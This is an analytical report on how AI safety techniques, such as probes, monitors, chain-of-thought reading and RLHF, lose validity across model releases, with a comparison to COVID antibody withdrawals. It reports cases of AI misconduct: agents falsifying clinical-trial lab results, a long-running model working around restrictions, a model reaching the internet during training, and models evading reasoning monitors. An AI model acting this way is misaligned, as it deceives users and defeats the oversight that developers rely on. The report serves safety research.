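In September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the models processed images. OpenAI advised customers in its *Changelog* to rerun their evaluations if their applications use images, which implied that other customers could keep their results. It could limit the advice this way because it knew which part of the system had been at fault.

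The same idea applies to robots, where a change of equipment can spoil an earlier improvement. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fix that stops working when the robot's gripper is replaced. If the record links the fix to the gripper, the engineers know to test the fix again. But a dependency missing from the record leaves a result marked as valid when it isn't.

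New weights are the hardest change to handle, because training adjusts numbers throughout a network and nobody can yet tell which behaviours a given adjustment leaves unchanged. A team keeping a cautious record would therefore mark nearly every result as out of date whenever a new model arrives, and would save revalidation work only on the smaller changes between releases. To save more, it would need experiments showing which kinds of result usually still hold for the next model.

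## Controlled comparisons: what carries over from one model to another

Measuring the invalidation probability q directly would require taking a technique that had passed its tests on one frontier model, repeating the tests on the developer's next model, and doing this over many releases. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement. The closest experiments either change the model less than a real release does or measure something slightly different. The deception classifier is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, so the most useful experiments for it are those on probes.

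### Behaviour of old and new models

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested an older and a newer model from each of nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Their benchmark, ODCV-Bench, puts a performance target in conflict with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one scenario, the model has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. It can report the shortfall or falsify ineligible patients' laboratory results, and at least one model falsified them.

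Each scenario comes in two versions, one that requires the target and one that only presents it as desirable. Each model attempted each version once. Four frontier models graded the runs from 0 to 5, and a median grade of 3 or more counted as a violation. The main scores exclude the grades these models gave their own runs.

| Family | Versions | Violations, older | Violations, newer | Change in points (95% interval) |
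|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) |
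| Minimax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max to 3.6-Max | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) |

Violations fell in five successors and rose in four. Only the rises for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than the noise expected with just 40 scenarios. None of the falls clearly exceeds that noise, although the average severity of the runs fell clearly for GLM, Minimax and Gemini. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) reports harmful-response rates of 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3% for Gemma 1 to 4, successive generations of a Google model family.

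Worse behaviour in a successor model is only a rough proxy for the failure of an alignment technique. OpenAI may have used different techniques on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.1, in which case the comparison doesn't test any one of them. Or the techniques may work as well as before, but on a model that is better at finding ways to cheat. When Li and colleagues compared two sizes of another OpenAI model, the larger one sometimes read the source code of its tools and exploited settings that the smaller one had left alone. A technique may also fail without the successor behaving worse, if the developer has added a better technique. And because the benchmark measures behaviour, it can't show whether a monitor would still have caught the violations. Li and colleagues rule out using it for causal claims about training.

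The value of q estimated from the table also depends on the pass mark, because q applies only to validations that held on the older model. If passing meant violations in fewer than 10% of runs, only GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed, and one of their two successors would have failed. If it meant violations in fewer than 50% of runs, eight older models would have passed, and only Grok's successor would have failed.

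Second, some pairs span several releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between the two GPT models in the table, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 between its two. If each pair spanned two releases with equal chances of a setback, two clear rises in nine pairs would correspond to a setback rate of about 12% per release, rather than 22%.

### Training methods on a second model

A better test of a training method keeps the method fixed and changes the model. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published by Anthropic in August 2026) includes such a test. AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed methods,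 used each one to train a small model for about half an hour on one GPU, and shared the scores so that the other agents could build on them.

The researchers then applied a leading method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The gain carried over for all ten failures on a test the agents had never seen. This is good evidence that the methods were not tuned to one network, although ten successes are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 26% for gains not carrying over.

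The agents developed the methods on open models with two to seven billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. A larger model can come from the same generation as a smaller one and have much the same training data, whereas a new generation may bring new data, longer reinforcement learning and kinds of misbehaviour that the old tests don't cover. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

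One experiment used a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best data set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

If a new model makes an old training method useless, agents may therefore find a replacement in two or three days. That would remove much of the research time from a fall-back, but only for failures that existing tests can measure. Each model also needs freshly curated tests, and Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 responses by hand before accepting a benchmark. Their check for lost abilities could miss drops of around 11 points, and scores for following instructions fell with all ten methods. A developer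 would have to test such a method further before using it in a product, so the two or three days do not cover all of the revalidation time R.

A technique that the developer has left unchanged may also lose its effect on a new model, as OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) illustrates. Midtraining is a stage between a model's basic training and its later training for particular uses. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, mostly fictional, in which AI systems behave well. They trained a second copy on as many documents in which AI systems behave badly, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding but no safety training.

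The three copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. In chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples scored about the same on most measures, and both did at least as well as the third. On agentic tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning affected alignment outside the documents' domain more than the documents had.

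A developer that lengthens reinforcement learning for its next model could therefore unintentionally override an earlier stage of alignment training. The only evidence for this is one run of each kind with one type of document, and it doesn't show how much of the effect reinforcement learning erased and how much never extended to realistic tasks. The safety training that a commercial model receives might have strengthened or weakened the effect.

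### Moving a finished update

Normally a developer has to repeat its fine-tuning on each new base model. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried to avoid this by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and adding the difference to the next base model. They took the difference from Meta's Llama 3.0 and added it to Llama 3.1, both with eight billion parameters.

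The old update worked almost as well on the new model as on the old one. It raised Llama 3.0's score for following instructions from 34.5% to 76.6%, and Llama 3.1's from 36.4% to 83.3%. On all six tests, its effects on the two models differed by less than five points. Although the update carried over almost completely by this measure, it still left Llama 3.1 well behind Meta's own fine-tuned version on a set of competition mathematics problems, solving 29.9% compared with 50.3%.

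Lin and colleagues also found that transferring an update can sharply lower a model's score when the two models are further apart. They took five public checkpoints (saved stages) from the basic training of one model, OLMo 2, and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data. The update from the earliest checkpoint raised that checkpoint's score on school mathematics from 13.2% to 45.1%, but applying it to the last checkpoint cut the score there from 65.5% to 19.6%. The update from the fourth checkpoint raised the last one's score to 77.1%, slightly more than fine-tuning it directly did. These were tests of ability, so it is unknown whether a trained habit of refusing or telling the truth would carry over as well.

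### Probes keep their ranking more often than their threshold

A probe scores each input and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. After a model update, the scores may no longer separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, or they may still separate them but have shifted relative to the threshold. Researchers usually measure the separation by the AUC, the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for a useless one.

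Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of a stronger one. Across two test sets, the AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053, so the probes separated harmful from safe requests almost as well as before, or slightly better. The direction in the network that distinguishes the two kinds of request had turned by 17° to 35°, but the size of the turn did not predict the change in accuracy, so measuring it can't replace testing the probe on the new model.

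*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for truthfulness. It tested probes trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 to tell true statements from false ones. On the chat version, their accuracy was within four percentage points of that of probes trained on the chat version itself.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, got much worse results after fine-tuning than Tsatsos did. Duan applied 12 kinds of update to two small models and made 2,520 comparisons. Compressing the weights to save memory lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases, but fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. The rate also varied with what the probe was trained to detect, from 8% for refusals to 57% for private information. The gap with Tsatsos may be due to where the probes read. Duan used six fixed depths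 and only the last token of the input, while Tsatsos chose the best depth for each probe and averaged over several tokens. If so, a team could lower q by choosing more carefully where its probe reads.

A deployed probe may still raise too many or too few alarms. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model but kept the probe and threshold. Five of their updates were from one released version to the next.

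| Update | New false-alarm rate as a multiple of the old | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1, base | 3.2 | 42% to 57% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, chat | 2.3 | 77% to 84% | 0.981 to 0.981 |
| Mistral 0.1 to 0.2, chat | 0.06 | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, chat | 1.0 | 74% to 70% | 0.979 to 0.975 |
| Phi-3 to Phi-3.5, chat | 1.2 | 73% to 74% | 0.978 to 0.977 |

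The AUC barely moved in any of the five cases, but in three the false-alarm rate at least doubled or halved. The Mistral case is the most worrying, because the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before. The developer would probably notice only that false alarms had almost stopped, and might take that as good news.

The false-alarm rate at least doubled or halved in 11 of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons. Most of the 11 were steps from a base model to a fine-tuned one, and the largest raised the rate from about 1% to 15%. In the four comparisons where an already fine-tuned model was trained further, the rate changed by less than a factor of two. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms instead of 1%, the rate at least doubled or halved in only six of the 18 comparisons, including one of the five version steps.

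A shifted threshold is simple to fix. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold so that it again flagged 1% of them. This returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine comparisons in the first phase of their study, and it needed no new labels. They also tried a quick check that a team could use soon after a release to find out whether its threshold still held. The check uses only the average and spread of the scores on stored prompts. It caught 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A check based on AUC caught 2%.

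A probe that no longer separates its classes needs a larger repair. Duan ran the old and new models on the same unlabelled inputs, learned to translate the new model's internal activity into the old model's, and applied the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 failures in the test, where a repair meant recovering at least half of the lost AUC. When Shire and Kim tried a similar translation, one way of fitting it left the false-alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. A team that uses this repair would probably still have to reset the probe's threshold afterwards.

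These experiments mostly concern harmful requests, which are easier to label than deception. Tsatsos found that the probes respond partly to how alarming a request sounds, and such simple features may transfer unusually well. The models are also open and much smaller than frontier models, and successive versions kept the same internal size. Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the internal size changed and the old probe could not work on the new model.

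The closest evidence on deception comes from a 2024 Anthropic study of "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. According to Tsatsos's review of earlier work, the internal directions that revealed the trigger transferred well between sleeper agents built on the same base model, but not across base models. If the same is true of the deception classifier, it might keep working for several releases built on one base model, then need retraining when the base model changes.

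### Steering vectors and learned features

A steering vector is a fixed pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Du and colleagues found that steering can fail on models where reading still works. A truthfulness vector from the base version of Llama 3.1 worked about as well on the chat version as the chat version's own vector. But removing the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. A direction from a separate fine-tuned version of the same base model cut them to 36%. Fine-tuning had apparently built much of the refusal mechanism, so the base model did not contain it in the same form.

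Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, moved vectors that improve mathematical reasoning between base, chat and mathematics versions of the same models. Vectors moved from a base model to its chat version produced 55% to 94% of the gain that the chat version got from its own vectors. Across all 14 transfers, the median was about a third, and one transfer made the recipient worse. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), most vectors moved from smaller Llama 3 models to a larger one had effects similar to their original ones, but those models differed in size, not version.

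Researchers describe what a network represents by collecting recurring patterns in its activity, called learned features, into a dictionary. These dictionaries transfer between models with mixed results. Tsatsos cites one from the base version of Mistral 7B that described the chat version almost as well as the chat version's own dictionary did, and another, for a small Gemma model, that transferred poorly. In a model that links images and text, a dictionary learned before fine-tuning "effectively collapses" afterwards, according to *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026). By contrast, *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Qwen chat model on mathematics shifted mainly a small subset of its features. A monitor that relies on a few features could therefore keep working if they are outside that subset and fail if they are in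 it.

### Ranges for q and carry-over

For training methods, a q between about 0.1 and 0.45 per release seems defensible. The lower end counts only the two clear rises among the nine pairs on ODCV-Bench and treats each pair as two releases apart, which gives 12% per release. The upper end counts all four rises and treats each pair as one release apart. Both ends are weakened by using behaviour as a stand-in for the technique. Chen and colleagues' ten successes out of ten support the lower half of the range, but only for a change in model size. For a method applied before a long stage of reinforcement learning, q could be much higher if the developer changes that stage, but the midtraining study doesn't give a figure for this.

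The idea behind a training method and the tests for it usually carry over from one model to another, but the developer must repeat the training unless the finished update can be transferred. Lin and colleagues' results for such transfers range from nearly complete carry-over to serious damage. When a method falls back, it therefore normally returns to the start of validation. If the method no longer works when the developer repeats the training, it returns to the proof-of-principle stage, where automated researchers might shorten the search for a replacement to days.

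For probes, q depends on the criterion used for validation. On the five version steps, q was 0 for keeping the AUC within 0.05, 0.2 for keeping the false-alarm rate within a factor of two at a 5% target, and 0.6 for the same criterion at a 1% target. With only five steps, even the 0.6 estimate is compatible with true values from about 0.15 to 0.95. Duan's fine-tuning results suggest a q of around 0.5 for separation alone when a probe reads from a poorly chosen place. If the model's internal size changes, q is 1.

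In most of these cases, much of the work on a probe carries over to the new model. When only the threshold has moved, the team has to run stored prompts through the new model, which should take far less time than a full validation. When the probe itself has failed, the labelled examples and training recipe usually still apply, so the team can train a new probe without going back to the concept stage. Less may carry over for the deception classifier, because its examples are lies that an older model was instructed to tell, and a newer model may represent its own lies differently.

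## Case histories of techniques that lost or kept their standing

The experiments on transfer hold nearly everything fixed except the model. Inside a company, someone also has to notice that a technique has stopped working, decide what to do with the new model in the meantime, and repair or replace the technique. Four case histories give some idea of how this happens in practice.

A technique can lose its standing because it stops working on newer models or because a better test reveals a weakness it always had. Only the first is obsolescence. Researchers can distinguish the two by running the new test on the old model. If the technique passes on the old model but fails on the new one, it has become obsolete. If it fails on both, it should not have passed earlier. A forecaster should count obsolescence in the fall-back rate λ, because each release may cause more of it. A flaw discovered late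 belongs in p, the chance of passing a stage, and slower releases would not have prevented it.

| Technique | Stage before | What changed | Stage after | Time to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and controls for a long-running model | In use on earlier models | A more persistent model | Rebuilt, then back in limited use | Not published |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | In use, with good test results | Models that solve more without writing it down | Still in use, on weaker evidence | No return so far |
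| Sparse autoencoders | Proof of principle | A comparison with a simpler method | Research tool with lower priority | None to measure |
| Training from human preferences | In products since 2022 | A series of new models | Still in use, after new training for each base model | Hidden, because the work comes before release |

### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave it to a limited group of staff and monitored it. The model then misbehaved in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

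The trouble came from the model's persistence. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. Controls that judged one action at a time were poorly suited to this behavior because, in some cases, each step looked acceptable but the whole sequence was not.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It had also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low in severity. It then restored limited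 access and, as of 20 July, had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

A single new model set evaluations and monitoring back by different amounts. Evaluations returned to the validation stage, because OpenAI still knew how to write tests but needed new ones. Monitoring went back further, at least to proof of principle, because judging a whole session requires a different design from judging one action. OpenAI does not say when the pause began or how long it lasted. Its length would have been one of very few direct observations of how long a full repair takes.

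This looks like obsolescence, because a restriction works until a model pushes hard enough to get past it. The weak points in the restrictions may well have existed before, but OpenAI reports that earlier models gave up where this one found a way through, which is close to running the new test on the old model.

The case also shows that the model of fall-backs is incomplete. It treats revalidation as repeating agreed tests on the new AI model, but in this case the agreed tests were out of date, and a team that only reran them could have recorded no lapse in validation. The revalidation time R should therefore include the time needed to find out what the old tests miss, and some of that work may be possible only once people are using the new AI model.

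Replaying known failures is also about the easiest test for safeguards built in response to them. Later evidence is somewhat better because it comes from an incident that nobody had designed the system around. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of its coding agent. In September, a model reached the internet during training. The expanded system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

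### Reading a model's written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor that reads it can sometimes catch a plan to misbehave before the model acts. The July 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that this ability might depend on how developers went on to train their models. For example, much longer reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from readable language.

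Chain-of-thought monitoring did well for a while. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI still called its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", and found that models struggled to control what they wrote in it.

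Six months later it released GPT-6 Astra. The technology site Gizmodo quotes the model's safety documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use its reasoning, compared with earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, has since found the same trend. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI has learned mental arithmetic and can dodge monitoring?"), AISI found that recent models can solve much harder mathematics problems without writing down any steps. Lindsey, at Anthropic, reports a similar jump for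 Claude Mythos 5.2 over earlier Claude models in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

The evidence for obsolescence is stronger here than in the other cases, because the testers compared successive models and the older ones did better. There is also a plausible cause. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that unwritten reasoning in OpenAI's models improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a blog post by draganover (2026), collects further evidence of the link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning.

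These are measures of what models can do, and Wang and colleagues call them imperfect proxies for whether a monitor would catch real misbehaviour. A model that can reason silently may still write its plans down. Astra evaded monitors mostly in tests where it was instructed to, and OpenAI found it less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. Monitoring has therefore become weaker, but OpenAI's tests do not suggest that Astra needed it more than its predecessor did.

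In the fall-back model, a validation holds in full until a release undoes it. Written reasoning has instead lost value gradually, more like the depreciating stock of research described earlier. A developer can set a pass mark to decide when the loss counts as a failure, but then the date of the fall-back depends on the mark as much as on the models. OpenAI kept using the technique and promised additional monitoring of the reasoning when it announced Astra, but the technique still counts as deployed only if the weaker results are good enough.

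Waiting for the next model probably won't help, because developers try to improve text prediction with every new base model. If the link holds, each generation will tend to be harder to monitor in this way than the last. This is the closest real match to the theoretical case in which a technique's chance of revalidation keeps shrinking and it may never regain its standing.

A deliberate repair might work, though. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that substantially restored readable reasoning in research models that had lost it, some through compression and others through direct pressure on their reasoning from a monitor during training. The method also made unaltered models' reasoning more useful for predicting their behaviour. This is a proof of principle. The damaged models are an imperfect guide to frontier models, whose reasoning seems to be getting harder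 to monitor because the underlying networks are better.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons in a language model often seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes the model's internal activity hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The dictionaries of learned features in the transfer experiments come from such networks. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to one recognisable concept. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* dates the breakthrough to 2023, when a team found readable features in an artificially simple model of 512 neurons.

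In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests sent to Gemma 2. Some requests were disguised with jailbreaks that were not in the detectors' training data. A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used one autoencoder feature couldn't even fit its training examples. A detector that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the probe.

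The team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool, partly because autoencoders had helped the team find faults in its own data. The team would not have changed course on this result alone, but other groups had found much the same. For instance, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods performed as well as autoencoders, even on tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising.

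A new model probably doesn't explain any of this, because the team had already published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and the technique failed in a new test on that same model. The earlier enthusiasm rested largely on how sensible the features looked, and as Smith and colleagues point out, nobody has a list of a model's "true" features to compare them with. According to the blog post, methods that had worked on simplified models also failed on real ones. Real language models existed all along, so this was a failure to scale up from a proof of principle. In a stage-gate estimate, autoencoders count as a technique that did badly in its first serious attempt at validation, and counting them as a fall-back would make λ too high.

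Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how networks work. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is the team's late discovery that a complete account has proven difficult. Other reasons involve new models. They do more of their thinking without writing it down, and some have attacked real systems, so the company now needs tools that can inspect a model's internal activity and explain what went wrong. New models made the long-term programme a worse use of time, but they did not break any of its methods.

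Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Neither change meant abandoning autoencoders. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described them as a valuable tool.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made by training two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training method worked on three Claude models, but each tool starts as a copy of one particular model, so a new model normally needs a new tool.

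Researchers are also returning to the older approach of reading single neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence when they concluded that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily. If he is right, this is another late discovery, but one that favours the technique. But he also finds that newer architectures are easier to read. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one old image model made sense, but 99% to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons in open language models generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

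A new AI model can therefore revive a technique as well as break one. The fall-back model has no term for revival, because each release either moves a technique back to an earlier stage or leaves it where it was. Its forecasts may therefore be too pessimistic for techniques that have gone unused for years.

### Training from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the longest record of the four. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI, recounts its early history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

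Paul Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015, and the first project, published in 2017, went surprisingly well. He planned to have a version for language models by the first half of 2018, but says this estimate was about 2.5 times too optimistic. A prototype in mid-2017, on an older kind of network, did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger team finished its first language-model project in 2019, and after a follow-up project the method seemed ready for production. By 2022, about five years after the first paper, RLHF was part of ChatGPT's training.

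New models may have helped here too, since the method stalled on one kind of network and succeeded on the next. But by then OpenAI had also assigned more people to the work and built much of the necessary infrastructure, which may explain the success instead.

The idea behind the technique has kept its standing for nine years, but developers usually have to repeat the training and testing on each new base model, as with other training methods. Some of the old ratings may still be useful, but they compare answers from older models, and a better model makes different mistakes that people may find harder to spot.

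By the definitions used here, RLHF falls back to the start of validation with every new base model. Outsiders don't notice because developers do the work before release. This is the case described in the theory section, where a developer holds the model until the technique is ready, with the delay built into the normal schedule. RLHF's unbroken record in products is therefore compatible with a q close to 1 for new base models.

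Developers also have an unusually strong reason to pay for that work, because RLHF makes their products more useful. A deception classifier brings in no direct revenue and may cost money through false alarms. The history of RLHF is therefore probably too optimistic a guide to alignment techniques in general.

Commercial use also doesn't prove that a technique works as intended. In the comments under Christiano's post, one reader credits most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano replies that ordinary training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that the head-to-head comparisons he has seen suggest a real but modest difference. He had expected from the start that simple versions of RLHF would run into trouble, because people have difficulty judging the consequences of a model's actions. A model trained this way may learn to avoid whatever looks bad while still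 doing harm that looks fine. If future models do work that people can't evaluate, RLHF could become obsolete for that work even though the weakness was known in advance.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

New models clearly weakened two of the four techniques, but setting q at a half on that basis would be a mistake. Collecting more case histories like these would not fix the estimate.

Calculating a rate requires counting every occasion on which a technique was tried on a new model, including those when it kept working, which are rarely reported. Failures are more newsworthy, but the people who know about them choose which to report. OpenAI's account of its own paused model ends with a successful repair, and a company that never found a fix would have less reason to publish. Research teams can also drop a technique without announcing it. Smith and colleagues did not think their results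 suited a paper and posted them as informal notes, but a team with less interest in the debate might not have posted anything.

These biases distort estimates of q in opposite directions. Suppose techniques meet new models 100 times and fall back 10 times. If half of the fall-backs but only 5% of the survivals become public, the public record will contain five fall-backs and four or five survivals, and q will appear to be about 53% instead of 10%. Now suppose 40 of the 100 fall back, mostly through quiet abandonment, and only four of those become public, along with 12 of the 60 survivals. Then q will appear to be 25% instead of 40%. Nobody knows the actual reporting rates, so the estimates can't be corrected for them.

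The time to return has the same problem. The length of a repair can be measured only once it is finished, so published cases will tend to be the quick ones. Even the finished repair described here was reported without dates.

Calculating a usable rate would require developers to list their techniques before each release and report afterwards what happened to each. AISI's tests of monitorability are a small step in that direction, because the institute has tracked the same properties in successive models before release.

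## Records from medicine: treatments overtaken by a changing virus

Drug regulators keep much better records than AI developers do of products that lose their standing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the dates on which it authorises a medicine for emergency use and on which it restricts or withdraws that authorisation, usually with the reason. It lists every such product, so failures are as easy to find as successes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA restricted or withdrew its authorisations for a whole class of these medicines because the virus had changed.

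The treatments were monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made copies of a single antibody that attaches to the virus's spike protein and stops the virus from entering cells. An antibody fits one small patch of the spike, so a variant in which that patch has changed may escape it completely. The deception classifier similarly depends on one network's internal activity.

### Six products and six losses

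The table covers the six antibody products that the FDA authorised against the virus from 2020 to 2022. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* archive gives the starting dates. Each end date is the day the agency stopped use nationwide, according to its own notices or state publications that relayed them, such as the Louisiana Department of Health's *FDA Restricts Use of Monoclonal Antibody Sotrovimab to Treat COVID-19* (2022) and the State of Maine's *Evusheld No Longer Authorized for Emergency Use in the U.S* (2023).

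| Product | Authorised | Variant responsible | Use stopped | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamlanivimab | 9 November 2020 | Several early variants | 16 April 2021 | 5.2 |
| Casirivimab with imdevimab | 21 November 2020 | Omicron | 24 January 2022 | 14.1 |
| Bamlanivimab with etesevimab | 9 February 2021 | Omicron | 24 January 2022 | 11.5 |
| Sotrovimab | 26 May 2021 | Omicron BA.2 | 5 April 2022 | 10.3 |
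| Bebtelovimab | 11 February 2022 | Omicron BQ.1 and BQ.1.1 | 30 November 2022 | 9.6 |
| Evusheld (tixagevimab with cilgavimab) | 8 December 2021 | Several Omicron variants, led by XBB.1.5 | 26 January 2023 | 13.6 |

The median is about 11 months, and no product lasted 15 months. Ordinary drug attrition does not include these losses, because all six products had already reached patients. In this pipeline, fall-backs mattered more than anything that happened before authorisation. A forward-only estimate would have counted all six products as successes, although doctors could use none of them by the end of January 2023.

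Actemra, also in the archive, serves as a rough control. It is an antibody too, but it acts on the patient's immune system rather than on the virus. The FDA authorised it in June 2021 and did not revoke the authorisation until August 2025. One product is weak evidence, but we would expect this contrast if the changing virus caused the losses.

Omicron ended the use of two products on the same day, as the FDA announced in *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* (Cavazzoni, 2022). Drugs that attack other parts of the virus did better. In September 2025, the FDA still expected three antiviral drugs, including Paxlovid, to work against the variants then circulating (*Frequently Asked Questions on the Emergency Use Authorization for Pemgarda (pemivibart)*, 2025). A developer would similarly get more protection from safeguards that depend on different properties of a model than from several classifiers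 that rely on the same signal.

### Choosing the date of a loss

The end dates depend partly on how much resistance the FDA would accept. According to the FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*, about 20% of sequenced viruses were resistant to bamlanivimab in the month before the agency revoked the drug's authorization, up from 5% in mid-January. For sotrovimab, the FDA waited until BA.2 caused more than half of cases in every region (American Pharmaceutical Review, *FDA Updates Sotrovimab Emergency Use Authorization*, 2022), and for Evusheld, until resistant variants caused more than 90% of infections.

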